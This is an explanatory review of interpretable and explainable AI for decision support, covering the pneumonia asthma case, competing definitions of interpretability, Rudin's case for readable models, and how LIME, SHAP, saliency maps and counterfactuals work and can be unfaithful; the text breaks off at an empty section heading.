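# Interpretable, explainable and trustworthy AI for decision support, and whether explanations help users

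## Why do people want decision-support systems explained?

A decision-support system is a computer system that gives a person a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. A hospital doctor might use one to estimate a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, and a loan officer might use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay. People have wanted reasons along with the advice for almost as long as these systems have existed. MYCIN, a medical system from the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*).

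People who want a system explained tend to mix three different goals. Interpretability means that people can understand how the system reaches its outputs. Explainability means that the system can give reasons for an output. Trustworthiness means that the system and the people responsible for it deserve to be relied on. Researchers distinguish interpretability from explainability in different ways. A system can also meet one of these goals and miss another. For example, a rule may be short enough for anyone to read but still give bad advice.

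### How a prediction becomes a decision

Most such systems today contain a model, a mathematical procedure that uses facts about a case to make a prediction. Each kind of fact, such as age or blood pressure, is called an input feature. Developers create the model by running a training program on past cases with known outcomes, rather than writing it by hand. The program adjusts the model until its predictions fit those outcomes well. Developers then test the model on cases they kept out of the training.

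A project in Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s went through these steps and became the field's best-known cautionary tale. It aimed to find pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less and is usually more comfortable. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) trained eight kinds of model on the records of 9,847 hospital patients and tested them on 4,352 others. Clinical experts had picked 46 features, including age, asthma, breathing rate and chest X-ray findings. About 11% of the patients died.

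Most of these models estimate each patient's probability of death. Somebody then chooses a cut-off below which the system labels a patient "low risk", and a doctor decides what to do with the label. Cooper and colleagues meant the label to be one factor among several, along with the likely time to recovery, whether family members could help at home, and what the patient preferred.

Accuracy alone can be a poor guide to where a model should draw the line between "low risk" and "high risk". Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, used the same patients and varied the penalty for wrongly calling a patient low risk. When this penalty was no larger than the one for wrongly calling a patient high risk, the model classified 90% of the test patients correctly but labelled 422 of the 451 patients who died as low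 risk. Since about nine in ten patients survived, a model could score 90% by calling nearly everyone low risk. The project's clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the "low-risk" patients to die. The model that met this requirement classified only about 45% of the test patients correctly, because it put most of the survivors in the high-risk group, but just 15 of the 1,521 patients it called low risk had died.

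The models also differed in how well a person could follow them. Ambrosino and colleagues used if-then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk." A person can read such rules one at a time, though a full model in the 1997 study contained between 90 and 427 of them. A neural network passes the features through layers of simple units, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and transforms it. The pneumonia network had about 600 weights, and a doctor could read them all without learning why a patient got a high score. A model whose workings people cannot follow is called a black box. Cooper and colleagues considered this a weakness of their network because it was hard for researchers to inspect what it had learned or add medical knowledge that the records lacked.

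### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a rule-learning program that found that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia; Caruana (2017) adds some detail in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so the researchers raised the rule at a project meeting. The doctors said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care. Asthmatics probably also noticed trouble with their breathing sooner and sought help earlier. This care was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

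Using the system as planned would have been dangerous because it labelled asthmatics low risk and so would have recommended treating them at home, without the care that had kept their death rate down.

Testing on the held-back records could not have caught the problem, because the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients. The asthmatics among them had received the same intensive care, so a model scored well for rating them low risk. Cooper and colleagues had acknowledged the weakness in general terms, stating that their method assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had no ideal data to replace this assumption, because a trial that sent pneumonia patients home at random would be unethical. The assumption fails for asthma, and doctors noticed because they could read the rule linking asthma to low risk.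 The rule gave only the association, so they had to use their medical knowledge to explain the cause.

According to Caruana and colleagues, the neural networks were the project's most accurate models, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on real patients. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that in its basic form gives each feature a single weight. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a researcher could correct it by changing the weight for asthma from negative to zero or a positive number. The team also knew ways to fix the asthma problem in the network, such as retraining it without asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because it might have learned similar patterns that no rule had happened to reveal. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, and the network might have rated them as low risk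 for the same bad reason.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's patient records with a newer kind of readable model. The model adds up scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and a graph shows the score for every value of a feature. The total is the logarithm of the odds of death, which the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) converts to a probability. A total of −2.2 corresponds to the average risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, and one point would raise that risk to about 23%. Anyone can see from the graphs what each feature contributes, and an expert can redraw a graph that looks wrong.

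This model showed the asthma pattern again. It also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause, and proposed editing those graphs too if further investigation confirmed this. The model's readability did not make it less accurate. Accuracy was measured as the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The new model scored 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a common black-box method.

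Editing a model still takes judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes the same repair, setting the effect of asthma to zero, and calls it conservative because it gives asthmatics average risk when their risk should arguably be higher. Whether to make the repair at all depends on how the model will be used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should leave the asthma effect in.

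The case has become a standard argument for models that people can read. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) present it near the start of their tutorial *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and warn that interpretability is not the same as safety, though it can help expose safety problems. The 1995 and 1997 papers do not mention the asthma rule, so the account rests on the later recollection of people who took part. The researchers also inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern, without finding it there directly. The inference is plausible because simpler models trained on the same kind of data had learned the pattern.

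Turning down the more accurate model also means accepting less accurate predictions. The difference was small on these records, where the error rates of all eight models in the 1997 study were within one percentage point of each other. It was much larger on another of the project's datasets, where the network scored 0.86 on the measure just described and logistic regression scored 0.77. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) again found that a neural network was the best predictor, this time among 11 models. They argued that even small gains in prediction are worth having for a disease this common and costly.

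### Who wants an explanation

Researchers and doctors caught the asthma rule while working on the models, before any physician had used one with a patient. People also want explanations in other situations. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a study of European legal requirements, distinguishes four audiences that want different things from explanations.

The user is the person who makes the decision with the system's help. According to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), users need to decide whether and how to act on an output, and to justify the action afterwards. The paper also counts an insurance company's clients as users, which blurs the useful distinction between people who make decisions and people affected by them. Users often have very little time. Someone who checks every alert about possible money laundering, for example, cannot spend an hour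 on each one.

Affected people are those the decision is about, such as patients or loan applicants. They want to know why a decision went against them so that they can challenge it or change something before they apply again. Martens and colleagues note that "Why did the system deny me credit?" is a different question from "Why am I not creditworthy?", and an explanation of the model answers only the first. The model may rely on something that is correlated with poor repayment but does not cause it.

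Developers want explanations so they can find out why a model performs badly on some cases, which features they could drop, and whether it has learned patterns that make no sense. For some years they were the main audience for explanations. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations and found that machine-learning engineers were the most common users of explanations, mostly to check a model before release. Few organisations showed explanations to the people outside who were affected by the results.

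Auditors evaluate the system or a particular decision, usually after the fact. They include regulators, judges and a company's own risk department. Internal reviewers at banks, for example, want to see how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, because an unexpectedly large change can indicate an unstable model.

An explanation can suit one of these parties but not another. Martens and colleagues give the example of a rejected loan applicant who receives a list of the 100 most important features, when the useful information is that $200 more income would have changed the result. A developer might want the long list. The bank may object to disclosing the precise income figure, because it can reveal the lending threshold.

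### Four claims about users

The case for showing explanations to users rests on four claims: that explanations help them spot errors, combine their own knowledge with the model's, learn about the task, and justify the decision. Experiments can test all four, but only if they compare users who see a prediction with an explanation against users who see the same prediction without one. Comparing them with users who have no system would not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. Martens and colleagues list winning acceptance for a system as a further purpose, but acceptance helps users only if the advice is worth following.

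The asthma story most closely fits the claim that explanations help users spot errors. A doctor who sees that asthma lowered a patient's score has a reason to set the score aside, which the words "low risk" alone would not provide. A test of this claim has to count how often users reject right advice as well as wrong advice, since a user who rejects everything will catch every error. Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation may instead lead people to follow a flawed output.

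Users also know things that are missing from the model's inputs, such as that a patient lives alone and has nobody to call for help. To combine this knowledge with a prediction, they need to know roughly what the prediction already reflects. If a patient's youth is the main reason for a low score, a doctor who treats youth as an additional reason to send the patient home counts it twice. An explanation meets this need if users make better decisions when they can see what went into the prediction.

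Researchers can test whether explanations help people learn by letting them work with explanations for a while, taking the system away, and checking whether they now do the task better than people who saw only predictions. Explanations can also teach people something false. For example, a medical student could wrongly conclude from the pneumonia models that asthma protects patients.

Justification matters because users answer for their decisions. A doctor who sends a patient home may have to defend that decision to the patient, a colleague or a court, and one company told Bhatt and colleagues that it had to "show your work" to customers when it decided whether to insure or lend to them. The need for justification is also the easiest to meet with an inaccurate explanation. In another of Martens and colleagues' examples, an explanation of a credit decision cites the applicant's stable employment,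 although the model never used that feature. A loan officer could repeat this to the applicant in good faith, and the applicant might accept it. A proper test therefore has to check whether the explanation matches the model, as well as whether it satisfies the listener.

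## How do interpretability and explainability differ?

Researchers and standards bodies use "interpretability" and "explainability" in incompatible ways. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) notes that many treat the words as interchangeable. Others distinguish them but disagree about which word has which meaning. Some of these disagreements are only about labels, but others concern real differences between systems, such as whether users see the model's own calculation or a separate account of its reasons that may be wrong.

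### One loan, two systems

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether applicants will repay. It could use a points table with five lines (the numbers here are invented):

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 |
| Debts above 40% of yearly income | +1 |
| Credit history shorter than two years | +1 |
| Income below $30,000 | +1 |
| Five years or more in the same job | −1 |

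The lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more. One applicant earns $45,000 and has kept the same job for six years, but has missed a payment and has high debts and a short credit history. The score is 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, so the lender refuses the loan. Anyone can redo the sum and see that with lower debts the applicant would have scored 2 and got the loan.

The lender could instead use a neural network that takes in 60 features. It puts the same applicant's risk of default at 31%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. Nobody can follow the network's thousands of weights, so a second program draws a chart of feature attributions, which assign each feature a share of the output. The chart starts from the average applicant's risk of 12%, adds 9 percentage points for the missed payment, 7 for the debts and 5 for the short credit history, and subtracts 2 for everything else. This is a post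 hoc explanation because a separate procedure produces it after the model is trained.

With either system, a loan officer can give the applicant the same three reasons for the refusal.

### What the definitions cover

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This includes explaining, so explainability has no separate meaning. By this definition, the points table is interpretable, and so is the network if people can understand its chart.

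Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on philosophy and psychology and treats interpretability and explainability as equivalent. Both mean the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) quotes this definition but concludes that explainability is "more than interpretability".

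The current international standard also uses one broad concept, but calls it explainability. The standards organisations ISO and IEC published it in September 2025 as a technical specification, TS 6254, whose introduction describes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. ISO/IEC (2025) define explainability as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". They acknowledge that some people call this interpretability, and decline to separate the two. They use the narrower term "intrinsic interpretability" for a model whose structure or content lets people understand how it decides. The points table meets this condition, but a model with millions of parameters usually does not, even if the developer publishes them all.

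Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the word covers several distinct ideas and split it in two. Transparency concerns how the model works. Post hoc interpretability concerns what else people can learn from a model once it exists, for example from a chart, a written explanation or a list of similar past cases. Lipton then divided transparency into three kinds:

- Simulatability means that a person can take the inputs and the model and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time.
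- Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The points table is simulatable and decomposable. Whether it is algorithmically transparent depends on how the lender arrived at the points. The network's inputs are meaningful, but its weights are not, and no one can work through them by hand.

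These properties belong to particular models rather than to whole families of models. Lipton argued that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", because any of them can grow too large to follow. The largest of the pneumonia project's rule-based models was too large in this way. Developers can prevent this by limiting size, which is why *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of readable models, caps the depth of its decision trees.

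Decomposable models can also mislead. Lipton notes that a model may link flu vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other features include old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, the point for a short credit history might shrink or disappear if the lender added the applicant's age to the table.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, make nearly the same division but call both halves interpretability. "Model-based" interpretability comes from building a simple model, and "post hoc" interpretability comes from extracting information from a trained one. They also distinguish predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the world, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation describes what the model has learned. The points table may predict default poorly, but a reader who adds up the points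 correctly has an exact account of what it did. The network's chart may misdescribe how the network works even when the network's prediction about the applicant is correct.

Their definition of the field originally covered "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data", which here means facts about borrowers. *Selecting Interpretability Techniques for Healthcare Machine Learning models* (2024) quotes a later wording that adds relationships "learned by the model". An auditor needs the wider version because the model may have learned something false about borrowers.

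Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "interpretability" and "explainability" as opposites. Developers constrain the form of an interpretable model so that people can use it or so that it respects what they know about the subject. For example, it might have only a few terms, or its risk estimate might never fall as debts rise. An explanation, as most of the field uses the term, is a second model "supposed to replicate most of the behavior" of the black box. By these definitions, the points table is interpretable, and the network remains a black box however clear its chart is. Rudin would rather call many such charts summaries of predictions. A model can also be a black box because its owner keeps it secret, so even the points table would be one if the lender refused to show it to anyone.

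Broniatowski (2021) distinguishes explanation from interpretation in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An explanation describes the mechanism that produced an output, while an interpretation gives the output's meaning for the person who has to act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework keeps this distinction.

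In the loan example, the sum 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3 is an explanation in NIST's sense, and so is the attribution chart if it describes the network accurately. An interpretation would be something like "this applicant is much more likely than most to fall behind, so consider a smaller loan". Neither system includes one unless somebody adds it. So Rudin's main example of interpretability, a short model that people can read for themselves, provides what Broniatowski calls an explanation.

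| Source | Points table | Network with attribution chart |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | Interpretable | Interpretable, if people understand the chart |
| Miller | Interpretable or explainable, as far as people understand the decision | The same |
| ISO/IEC | Explainable, with intrinsic interpretability | Explainable, through a post hoc explanation |
| Lipton | Transparent | Not transparent, but has post hoc interpretability |
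| Murdoch and colleagues | Model-based interpretability | Post hoc interpretability |
| Rudin | Interpretable | Black box with an explanation |
| Broniatowski (NIST) | Explainable; interpretable once users know what 3 points mean for the decision | Explainable if the chart is accurate; interpretable once users know what 31% means for the decision |

### Which differences matter

It makes little practical difference whether the broad concept is called interpretability or explainability. The loan officer gains nothing from the choice.

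An explanation can be inaccurate when it comes from a separate procedure rather than from the model itself. The attribution chart can therefore misrepresent how the network works, whereas the points table shows the actual sum that produces the score. Researchers call the accuracy of such an account its faithfulness. A user who is told only that a system is "explainable" does not know whether its explanations might be unfaithful.

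Definitions also differ on whether an explanation has to describe what the system did. ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, the information on which the system based its decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to support the decision whether or not it influenced the system. An explanation may express either one, so the stable employment that the credit model never used could count as an explanation if it was enough to support the decision. American lending rules are stricter and require creditors to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Broniatowski).

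NIST's distinction between mechanism and meaning is also more than a matter of labels. A loan officer can know exactly how a score of 3 was calculated without knowing how often people with that score default. A developer tracking down a fault needs the mechanism, but Broniatowski argues that people making decisions usually need the meaning, with no more detail than the decision requires.

Finally, some definitions describe the model and others describe its effect on people. A developer can count the lines in a points table without involving its users, but applying the definitions from Doshi-Velez and Kim, Miller and ISO/IEC means testing whether loan officers understand the table.

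### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and build inherently interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for a person to follow. One reason is that explanations can be unfaithful to the black box. If an explanation matched it perfectly, people could use the explanation instead of the black box. An explanation that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and users may not know which cases those are.

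An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that doesn't. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations.

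The argument from faithfulness is strong against explanations meant to stand in for the whole model, but weaker against narrower statements. "With $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" can be exactly true of a black box, and the lender can check it by running the model again. Rudin objects to relying on such statements because they do little to help a user combine the model's output with facts the model lacks. COMPAS, for example, ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to consider it themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If the model were a short points table, a judge could see that the charge was not on it.

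Long and complicated models also give people more chances to enter wrong data. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one error.

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must predict less accurately, which is the usual objection to them. A chart in a 2016 announcement by DARPA, the US defence research agency, shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain, but it has no units on its axes and no data behind it. Rudin argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on properly prepared data, but limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and missed payments.

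### The evidence from tables of data

The most relevant test for a lender is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues instead submitted an interpretable model that adds up separate contributions from the features, and it won a prize. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted as well as black boxes on these data.

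In criminal justice, Rudin compares COMPAS with a model of three rules. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions.

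That comparison shows that courts can avoid a secret tool with little loss of accuracy. It is weaker evidence that interpretable models can match complex ones, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Other studies Rudin cites compare standard machine-learning methods with interpretable ones and find them about equally accurate at predicting reoffending.

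Readability can also improve accuracy. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the methods differed by at most 1% in performance. Much larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting them. In the end, the most accurate models were short and used meaningful features.

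The pneumonia results mostly fit the claim that readable models can match black boxes, except on one dataset, where a neural network clearly beat logistic regression. Logistic regression is one of the simplest readable methods, so a more flexible readable model might have narrowed that gap.

Rudin also offers a theoretical reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. The "Rashomon set" is all the models whose accuracy falls within a small margin of the best one. Many quite different models often fit a limited amount of data about equally well, so this set can be large. A large and varied set probably includes a simple model, though this isn't guaranteed. The argument depends on the set being large, which Rudin suspects is common.

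Finding the simple model can be hard. The program that produced the three rules for Broward County looks for the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the price of adding a rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when doing so reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list could take longer than anyone could wait, but mathematical shortcuts let the program find the best one for Broward County in under a minute. The formula also makes clear that simplicity has a price on any fixed set of training data. Rudin's claim is that the price is usually small, and that people can often earn it back by improving the data.

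Together these cases are a good reason to try a readable model first when the data come in a table. They do not show how often such a model will match the best black box, because they are only a handful of successful applications, and Rudin took part in several of the projects.

### The reply from images and text

Murdoch and colleagues agree that simple models work well when the relationship is simple, but expect them to lose accuracy on complex data such as images. A single pixel means almost nothing by itself, so a points table for pixels would be useless, however short. A network first has to combine pixels into edges, textures and shapes, and people cannot easily follow those steps.

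Rudin proposes building interpretability into the network. One such network identifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs stored as typical examples. It might match the head to one stored sparrow's head and the throat to another sparrow's throat. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species and chooses the species with the highest total. These comparisons are the calculation that produces its prediction. Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

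This shows that image models can be partly interpretable, but the bird network is much harder to read than a points table. Because the network learns what counts as similar, a user can see that it matched two heads but not why it scored the match so highly. In Lipton's terms, people can follow the last step but cannot simulate the whole model.

Lipton notes that with other kinds of raw data, simple models often match neural networks only after experts have turned the data into elaborate features. The weights are then easy to read, but the features may mean little to the user. Lipton also warns against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy institutions that distrust new methods, because winning doctors' trust with a weaker model could conflict with improving patients' health.

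The gap is even clearer for text, because no existing points table can read a hospital discharge letter as well as a large language model can. A developer could have a language model extract a few facts from the letter and pass them to a points table. This would make the final calculation readable, but the user would still have to check that the language model had extracted the facts correctly.

Post hoc explanations can help developers find faults even when the explanations are imperfect, as one of Rudin's own examples suggests. Researchers found that a network for reading chest X-rays was relying on the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of machine. Rudin says that an interpretable model, or even an explained one, would have exposed the problem. An imperfect explanation may still be a poor basis for deciding what to do about one patient.

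Rudin accepts that some high-stakes uses might need a black box, but reports never having found such a case. One of Rudin's proposed rules would forbid black boxes wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, but it would not settle cases where the black box is slightly better. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of an interpretable alternative. This seems more useful, because it replaces a general argument about accuracy with a measurement for the decision at hand. Organisations would still have to pay to build the alternative, and Rudin notes that many lack analysts who can build good interpretable models.

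### Research on the insides of networks

"Interpretability" is also the name of a research field that studies how neural networks, including those behind language models, work internally. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting unwanted behaviour that does not show in a model's written reasoning, and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). Some researchers remain more hopeful about the original aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*,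 Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. This work mainly serves developers and safety researchers, and a loan officer could not use an account of individual neurons to check a loan refusal.

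## How are explanations produced, and are they faithful to the model?

Several methods can produce a feature attribution chart like the one in the loan example, and they may give different numbers for the same applicant. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) identifies feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and similar past cases as the three most common types of explanation in decision support.

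Most of these explanations are local, meaning they cover a single prediction. A global explanation covers the whole model, such as a chart that ranks features by their average importance across thousands of applicants. Local and global explanations can differ without either being wrong. A recent bankruptcy might decide one application but rank near the bottom of the global chart, because very few applicants have one.

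### Approximating the model near one case

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply in the neighbourhood of one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, since it only has to run the model and never looks inside. It takes five steps:

1. Describe the case in terms a person can understand, such as the words in a text or the patches in an image.
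2. Make many altered copies, by removing words at random, greying out patches or changing the numbers in a table.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the less the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a short weighted sum of features to those outputs, and show the user its coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

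Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²,

where f is the model under explanation, z is an altered copy and π(z) is that copy's weight. A limit on the number of features in g keeps the result readable.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "atheism". The program classified 94% of the held-back posts correctly, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who saw this would know that the program had learned a quirk of the dataset and would fail elsewhere.

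LIME's explanation depends on the size of the neighbourhood it uses. Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk at 10% if their debts are below 40% of income, and at 25% otherwise. For someone at 35%, LIME gives debts no importance if the neighbourhood stays below 40%, but a lot if it extends past that threshold. Both results are accurate over their own range, but a user who sees only the coefficient cannot tell which range it describes. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random copies also make the results vary. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is far from linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the result to the user.

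### Dividing the credit between features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who earned it together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 20 with neither feature, 40 with only A, 30 with only B and 80 with both. The credit due to A depends on whether A arrives before or after B, so the method averages over both orders:

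| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| B first, then A | 80 − 30 = 50 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average | 35 | 25 |

A receives 35 and B receives 25, which together make up the change of 60 from 20 to 80. For any number of features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ],

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before i. With two features it is always one half.

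Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive feature attributions with three properties. First, the attributions plus a baseline value sum exactly to the model's output. Second, a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its attribution does not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee the first and third properties.

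A model with 60 features has more than a billion billion sets of features, so SHAP programs usually estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Most models also cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the output over values that the feature takes in other cases, and the starting value is the model's average output. Many versions simplify this step by assuming that features vary independently, which can produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

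Because of this averaging, SHAP's attributions differ from the model's own numbers even when the model is readable. The lender's points table adds 2 points for a missed payment. If one applicant in five has missed a payment, the average contribution is 0.4 points, so SHAP assigns this feature 1.6 points for an applicant who has missed a payment and −0.4 for one who has not.

A user can easily read too much into a Shapley value. In the two-feature example, A received 35, but removing A from the full case lowers the output by 50, from 80 to 30. The 35 also does not show what would happen if A changed slightly. The value describes only the model, so a large attribution for a patient's asthma would not mean that curing the asthma would change the patient's chance of survival. The pneumonia models had learned an association created by intensive care.

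### Highlighting parts of an image

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that contribute most to a network's output, so a radiologist might see a chest X-ray with a red patch over one lung. The simplest maps show the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad reduces noise by averaging these maps over many slightly altered copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. GradCAM uses one of the network's later layers and highlights broader regions. Guided Backpropagation traces the output back through the network and discards negative signals.

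All these maps show where in an image the network responded, but not which feature caused the response. A red patch over a lung could mean that the network detected a tumour or a mark left by the scanner in the same place.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. Their method searches for an altered case x′ that gives the desired output y′ and stays close to the real case x, by minimising

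λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term penalises missing the target output, and d measures the distance between the two cases. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target.

The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactuals are produced. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. With an ordinary squared distance, some counterfactuals included an impossible earlier grade average of −1.6 or 8.4. They then divided each change by how much that feature typically varies and added up the sizes of the changes, which favours altering few features. One student's counterfactual now changed only the exam score, from 39 to 34. For Black students, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

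A correctly computed counterfactual is faithful to the model, but it covers only one of many changes that would alter the output, and the nearest may be one that the applicant cannot act on. It also assumes that everything else stays fixed. In Wachter and colleagues' diabetes example, a patient learns what insulin level would have given a risk score of 0.51, but a treatment that changed the patient's insulin might also change their weight or glucose. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out such causal links because accurate causal models are hard to build, and argued that counterfactuals are useful without them.

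Similar past cases are the easiest explanations to understand. A loan officer might see three earlier applicants who resembled the current one, two of whom defaulted. A program finds these cases by measuring the distance between applicants, and whether they explain the model depends on how it measures distance. If the program matches applicants on age and income while the model relies mostly on missed payments, the three cases may be informative about borrowers but do not show why the model gave its estimate.

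### Testing saliency maps with a broken network

A convincing saliency map is poor evidence of faithfulness, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) demonstrated with a simple test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the network should change too.

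Gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed when parts of the network were randomised, but Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random. These nearly unchanged maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. A user could easily mistake an outlined bird for proof that the network had recognised the bird.

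With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was soon unrelated to the original. Much of the outline comes from multiplying by the image itself. When *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test without that multiplication, the maps changed when the weights were randomized.

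In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to memorise shuffled labels for the training images. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet some of their maps highlighted plausible parts of the picture. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), the methods that failed these tests had done well on other measures of quality.

Researchers have since used the random-weights check on new designs. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to an image model with built-in maps and finds that the maps change substantially. Passing the check shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but the map can still misrepresent what those weights do.

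### Methods that disagree

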